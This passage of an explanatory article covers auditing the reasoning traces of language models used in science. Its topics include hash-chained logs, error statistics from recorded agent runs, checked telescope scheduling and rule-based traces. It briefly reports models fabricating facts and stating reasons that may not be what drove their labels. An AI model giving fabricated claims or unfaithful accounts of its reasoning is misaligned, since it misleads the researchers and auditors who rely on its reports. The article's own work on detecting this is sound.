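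Ojewale and colleagues wrote example software that limits how much sensitive content it stores. For each request to a model, it saves the response time, codes calculated from the request and the response, and optionally a short preview. An astronomer who kept only these records would have no reasoning trace to read. Telescope images contain nothing private, so an observatory can also keep the full text.

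### Three entries in a chain

The codes are hashes. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and changing one letter of the text gives a completely different code. Ojewale and colleagues use a standard function called SHA-256 and include the previous entry's hash in each calculation:

hash of an entry = SHA-256(content of the entry + hash of the previous entry)

The software only adds entries to the end of the log. Here is an invented log with hashes shortened from 64 characters to four.

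| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21:04, the model labels alert 17 "supernova"; full trace | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 21:10, an astronomer approves the label | 7c1e | b240 |
| 3 | 22:30, the telescope observes alert 17 again | b240 | 95fa |

Suppose someone later changes "supernova" to "variable star" in entry 1. Anyone who recalculates that entry's hash gets, say, 03d9 instead of 7c1e. If the forger also replaces 7c1e with 03d9 in entry 1, it no longer matches the previous hash stored in entry 2, which is still 7c1e. Updating entry 2 to match changes that entry's own hash, which then no longer matches the copy in entry 3.

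To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate every later entry, which takes a computer a moment. The rebuilt chain is consistent, so only someone who had kept the original last hash, 95fa, could detect the change. In *Large-scale conversational data auditability via cryptographic commitments and hash-chained audit-ledger verification*, Ortiz-Gárces, Palacios and colleagues (2026) built a ledger of this kind from nearly four million records of public chatbot conversations. Their software detected all five kinds of tampering they tried. But they warn that someone who controls every stored copy can rebuild the chain undetected unless a trusted earlier hash exists elsewhere.

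Deleting the last few entries is even easier, because the remaining ones still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has truncated it, but this is true only if the auditor knows how the chain should end. The observatory could guard against both problems by emailing the latest hash to another institution every night.

A hash protects an entry only after someone has written it. If the trace in entry 1 describes a galaxy that isn't in the image, the chain preserves the false description. The chain also can't reveal that an astronomer ran the model five times and logged only the fifth run. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026), which is unrelated to Muellerklein's proposal of the same name, suggests a rule that would help. Under this rule, a system may not store a memory or clear a plan until it has written a record. An observatory could likewise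 have its software withhold each label until the log contains an entry for that run. Chang and Chang have not yet tested their proposal in a working system.

### What 558 recorded runs contain

In *OpenDiscoveryTrace*, Bansal and Balaji (2026) published records of 558 runs in which seven models worked on 124 scientific tasks in drug discovery, materials science, genomics and the analysis of papers. The record of each step has nine fields: step number, time, phase of the work, the model's thought, its action, the observation that followed, any error, the reason for any change of plan, and the model's confidence.

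Of these fields, software can observe the time, the tool call, the tool's output and an error message, but the thought and the confidence are the model's own statements. The software identifies some changes of plan by searching the model's text for words such as "mistake" or "let me correct".

The distinction matters for the main result. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 84% to 89% of their runs, as judged by another language model, but Claude made about 30 times as many errors per run as GPT-5.4. Bansal and Balaji also report that 66.7% of Claude's errors were misuse of tools, while 83.6% of GPT-5.4's were faulty reasoning. The counts for GPT-5.4 below are calculated from the rates they published.

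| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 124 | 124 |
| Successful runs, according to the judge | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Steps where the software detected an error | about 10 | about 310 |
| Reasoning errors, found by keyword | about 50 | 152 |

The difference in software-detected errors is real, and anyone who looked only at the final answers would have missed it. In one kind of error, a model sends a gene name to PubChem, a database that takes chemical names. But Bansal and Balaji also write that Claude attempted more complex tool use, so it may have had more chances to fail. They report errors per run, not per tool call.

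The comparison of error types is misleading. Claude had about three times as many reasoning errors as GPT-5.4, and they were a smaller share of its total only because it had so many tool errors. The keyword count is also a doubtful measure of reasoning. A model that writes "let me correct" may be checking its work carefully, and Claude wrote about twice as much text per run, which gave the software more chances to find such phrases.

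Bansal and Balaji found only one fabrication among 688 errors, probably because their method missed fabrications rather than because the models rarely produced them. Li and colleagues' chemistry models invented at least one in seven of the groups they claimed. Software that looks for error messages and admissions of a mistake won't detect an invented fact that the model states confidently.

The records also didn't help predict which runs had failed. Bansal and Balaji trained two small neural networks for this, and both scored below 0.42 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. A better method might predict failures better from the same records. For now, the records support conclusions about how the models work with tools, but an auditor can't use them to pick out the wrong answers.

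### Executed steps and the choices behind them

Richards and colleagues prefer records of executed actions to written reasoning. They argue that a record of tool calls, searches and subtasks gives "at least a lower bound on faithfulness" because the system carried out every action it lists. The record may still have gaps. Their experiments did not test this argument.

The argument is sound about what the system did but weaker about faithfulness, because a system can carry out a step and then not use the result. Suppose a model searches a catalogue for known variable stars near alert 17, finds none and labels the alert a supernova. A reader can confirm from the log that the search took place and returned nothing, but can't tell why the model chose that catalogue or whether it would have given the same label if the search had found a star.

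*Beyond Correctness* (2025), a paper on models that search for information, distinguishes three links that could fail. The search should follow from the need the model stated, the next reasoning step should use what the search found, and the answer should follow from all the information gathered. An execution log records the search and its result, but doesn't show whether any of these links holds.

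Sometimes a log does record part of the link between a result and the information behind it. *AgentTrails* (2026) describes software that turns the tool calls of scientific agents into a graph of which results fed into which calculations. In one physics task, about a hypothetical hydrogen atom, the graph shows several separately calculated quantities being combined into one constant. If a number from one tool goes into the next tool's formula, the later result depends on it. The evidence of dependence is much weaker when the model reads several results and then writes a label, because no formula connects the results to the label.

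For that last step, the laboratory can change the tool's output instead of the trace. It runs the alert again but has the software return a made-up match with a known variable star. If the label stays "supernova", the model probably didn't base it on the empty search. As with swapped file names, the laboratory needs a few unaltered runs for comparison. This works even with commercial models whose reasoning outsiders can't edit, because the laboratory controls what its own tools return.

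### Scheduling decisions that software checks

Another approach is to make the model state its reasons in a form that software can check. Xiao and Wang (2026), in *A Multi-Level Validation and Traceability Framework for AI-Generated Telescope Scheduling Decisions*, tried this on the decision that often follows a label, which is whether a telescope should interrupt its planned work to look at a new object. A language model proposes an action, and separate software checks the proposal before the telescope moves. The checks have five levels:

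- The instrument is available and the weather allows the observation.
- The proposal follows basic astronomical rules, such as using a valid filter and a time window that hasn't expired.
- Calculations such as the angle between two targets are right when ordinary software repeats them.
- Every target and instrument state that the model cites exists in the database.
- The wording fits the data, so that a source of interference described as "frequent" has several entries.

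The model must also break its reasoning into small units, each linking named fields in the database to a single conclusion. For example, a unit can link a target's priority and visibility to the action "change target". The software then arranges the units in a graph that shows which conclusions depend on which others.

Xiao and Wang tested the framework with Qwen3, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on 360 cases they constructed from past alerts. They counted an action as executable if it broke no hard constraint, and as acceptable if it also belonged to a set of good choices they had defined by separate rules.

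| Method | Executable | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 alone | 69.2% | 53.1% |
| With checks | 100% | 68.3% |
| With checks and a chance to correct failures | 100% | 92.8% |
| With checks, corrections and verified reasoning units | 100% | 94.4% |
| Conventional optimisation, no language model | 100% | 100% |

Most of the improvement came from checking the proposals and sending failures back to the model. Verifying the reasoning units added 1.6 percentage points, which is well within the uncertainty. Xiao and Wang report a larger gain from this step, 16.8%, in earlier tests that measured how many proposals passed validation. The conventional scheduler chose an acceptable action every time and ran in a fraction of a second, while the full system took about three minutes. Xiao and Wang see a use for language models mainly where the information is noisy or incomplete.

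The reasoning units may help an auditor more than they help the telescope. In one analysis, the software found more than 7,000 distinct paths from input to decision, but these used only 104 units from a knowledge base of expert reasoning. An astronomer could review 104 short arguments and correct any that are wrong, which would be impractical with 7,000. The number of units is small partly because the prompt gives the model a fixed vocabulary for its conclusions.

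The units are still the model's statements about its reasons. As with an exact quotation, the software can confirm that the cited priority exists, but not that it led to the decision. Xiao and Wang describe their checks as local, meaning that they cover each unit and its connections but don't establish whether the whole argument is right.

### When the trace is the computation

In a rule-based system, the reason for a decision is the rule that produced it. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues, 2026) describes AnFiSA, open-source software that sorts genetic variants with an ordered list of rules. The first rule that applies to a variant determines whether the software selects or rejects it. In the paper's example, the software selected 55 possibly harmful variants out of about 5.6 million.

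They print the trace for one of the 55, a change from C to T in the gene OBSCN. Slightly condensed, it has 14 steps. None of the first 13 applied. The first 11 include tests for a poor-quality reading, for a variant that at least 1% of people carry and for one that experts already consider benign. The next two test for particular patterns of inheritance. Step 14 tests for a variant that occurs together with a different variant on the other copy of the same gene. It applied, so AnFiSA selected the variant.

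This trace is complete and faithful because the software did nothing else. A geneticist can also use it to predict the outcome for a changed input. If the variant were present in 2% of people, step 5 would reject it and the software would not reach step 14. The language models' traces in Hase and Potts' experiments helped little with such predictions.

A decision can be wrong even if its trace is perfect, because the trace doesn't justify the 1% threshold or correct an error in the database that supplied the frequency. Bouzinier and colleagues add a check on the rules, in which whoever writes a rule must declare what kind of evidence it uses. If they declare evidence about a whole gene as evidence about a single variant, the software rejects the rule before it processes any variants.

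The same check works for rules written by a language model. A laboratory could therefore have a model draft the rules once, have experts review them, and use ordinary software to do the sorting. The model's reasons for proposing a rule would remain uncertain, but every later decision would have an exact trace. This works only when people can turn the task into explicit tests, which is easier for the frequency of a variant than for the shape of a smudge in a telescope image.

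### What the providers release

A laboratory can log only the text it receives, and commercial providers often withhold the original reasoning. According to the providers' documentation, OpenAI offered only summaries for its 2025 models, and Google returned "thought summaries" for Gemini 2.5. Anthropic returned the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet but switched with Claude 4 to summaries, which it said were written by a different model. These policies change, so the laboratory should record whether the text is raw or summarised.

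| What the laboratory has | Original text | Repeat runs | Experiments that edit the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model with its raw trace | Yes | As long as the laboratory keeps the model and its software | Yes |
| Commercial model with a summary | No | Until the provider retires the model | No |
| Commercial model with no reasoning text | No | Until the provider retires the model | No |

A summary doesn't meet the requirement that a record be original, and it makes omissions harder to interpret. If a colleague's guess appears once in a 4,000-word raw trace, the summary may leave it out. An auditor who finds no mention of the guess can't tell whether the model or the summariser omitted it. Provider terms also restrict what other researchers can see. Bansal and Balaji publish full traces only where these terms allow it, and otherwise release the tool calls and errors without the reasoning.

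When a provider retires a model, a laboratory keeps its saved text but can no longer run new tests, as happened with the Gemini version in Stoppa and colleagues' study. OpenAI and Anthropic also retire old models and publish the dates. A laboratory that depends on one of these models should run its tests while the model is available and save the results with the labels.

### Records that the law requires

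The US Food and Drug Administration's rules on electronic records, known as Part 11, apply to regulated laboratories and resemble the MHRA's guidance. They require secure, time-stamped audit trails that a computer generates whenever an operator creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not obscure the earlier entry. Part 11 dates from 1997 and doesn't mention a model's reasoning, but a laboratory that files a trace as part of a regulated record would have to protect it in the same way.

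The EU's AI Act requires AI systems it classes as high-risk to keep logs. Ojewale and colleagues summarise Article 12 as requiring automatic logs from which regulators can verify that a system operated as intended. Article 12 covers events during the system's operation, such as those that help identify a risk, and doesn't list reasoning text among them.

Article 2 exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A general commercial model may not qualify because it wasn't built only for research, but sorting telescope alerts isn't one of the Act's high-risk uses anyway. Software that classifies a patient's gene variants for treatment is much more likely to fall under the logging duty. For most scientific uses in this field, then, researchers, their journals and their funders decide whether to keep a log.

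### One label, field by field

*Building a Safe and Transparent Workflow* (Frutuoso, 2025) gives a checklist for clinical research that covers much of what a log needs, including the model version, prompts, settings, times, saved outputs and an expert's signature. A log can also record whether a person accepted, revised or rejected what the model proposed, as Muellerklein's software does.

The record below combines these for the invented telescope alert whose label came from the programme name "SN-followup" and a misread field number. In this example, the model is commercial and can search a catalogue. An entry is marked "observed" if software recorded the event or the text itself, and "asserted" if only the model's words support it. Entries by people need a third mark.

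| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Image file and its hash; full prompt, including "SN-followup" and field number 1897 | Observed |
| Model | Full version number, as returned by the provider | Observed |
| Settings | Thinking on; temperature; length limit | Observed |
| Time and operator | 21:04; account of the astronomer who started the run | Observed |
| Earlier runs of this alert | One, with the label "variable star" | Observed |
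| Tool call | Search for known variable stars within 2 arcseconds | Observed |
| Tool result | No match | Observed |
| Purpose of the search | "To rule out a known variable" | Asserted |
| Reasoning text | Provider's summary, marked as a summary | Asserted |
| Claim about the image | "The source lies in the outer arm of a spiral galaxy" | Asserted |
| Label | "Supernova" | Output observed; truth asserted |
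| Confidence | 0.9 | Asserted |
| Review | An astronomer finds no galaxy in the image and holds the label until a spectrum arrives | Entered by a person |
| Hashes | Previous entry's hash and this entry's hash | Observed |

The astronomer can reject the galaxy claim by looking at the image, and she can see from the earlier run that the label isn't stable. The text that decided the label appears only in the log's input field. If the log had kept only the image and the reasoning, she would have no reason to suspect the programme name. Because it has the full prompt, she can rerun the alert without "SN-followup", without the field number, and without both.
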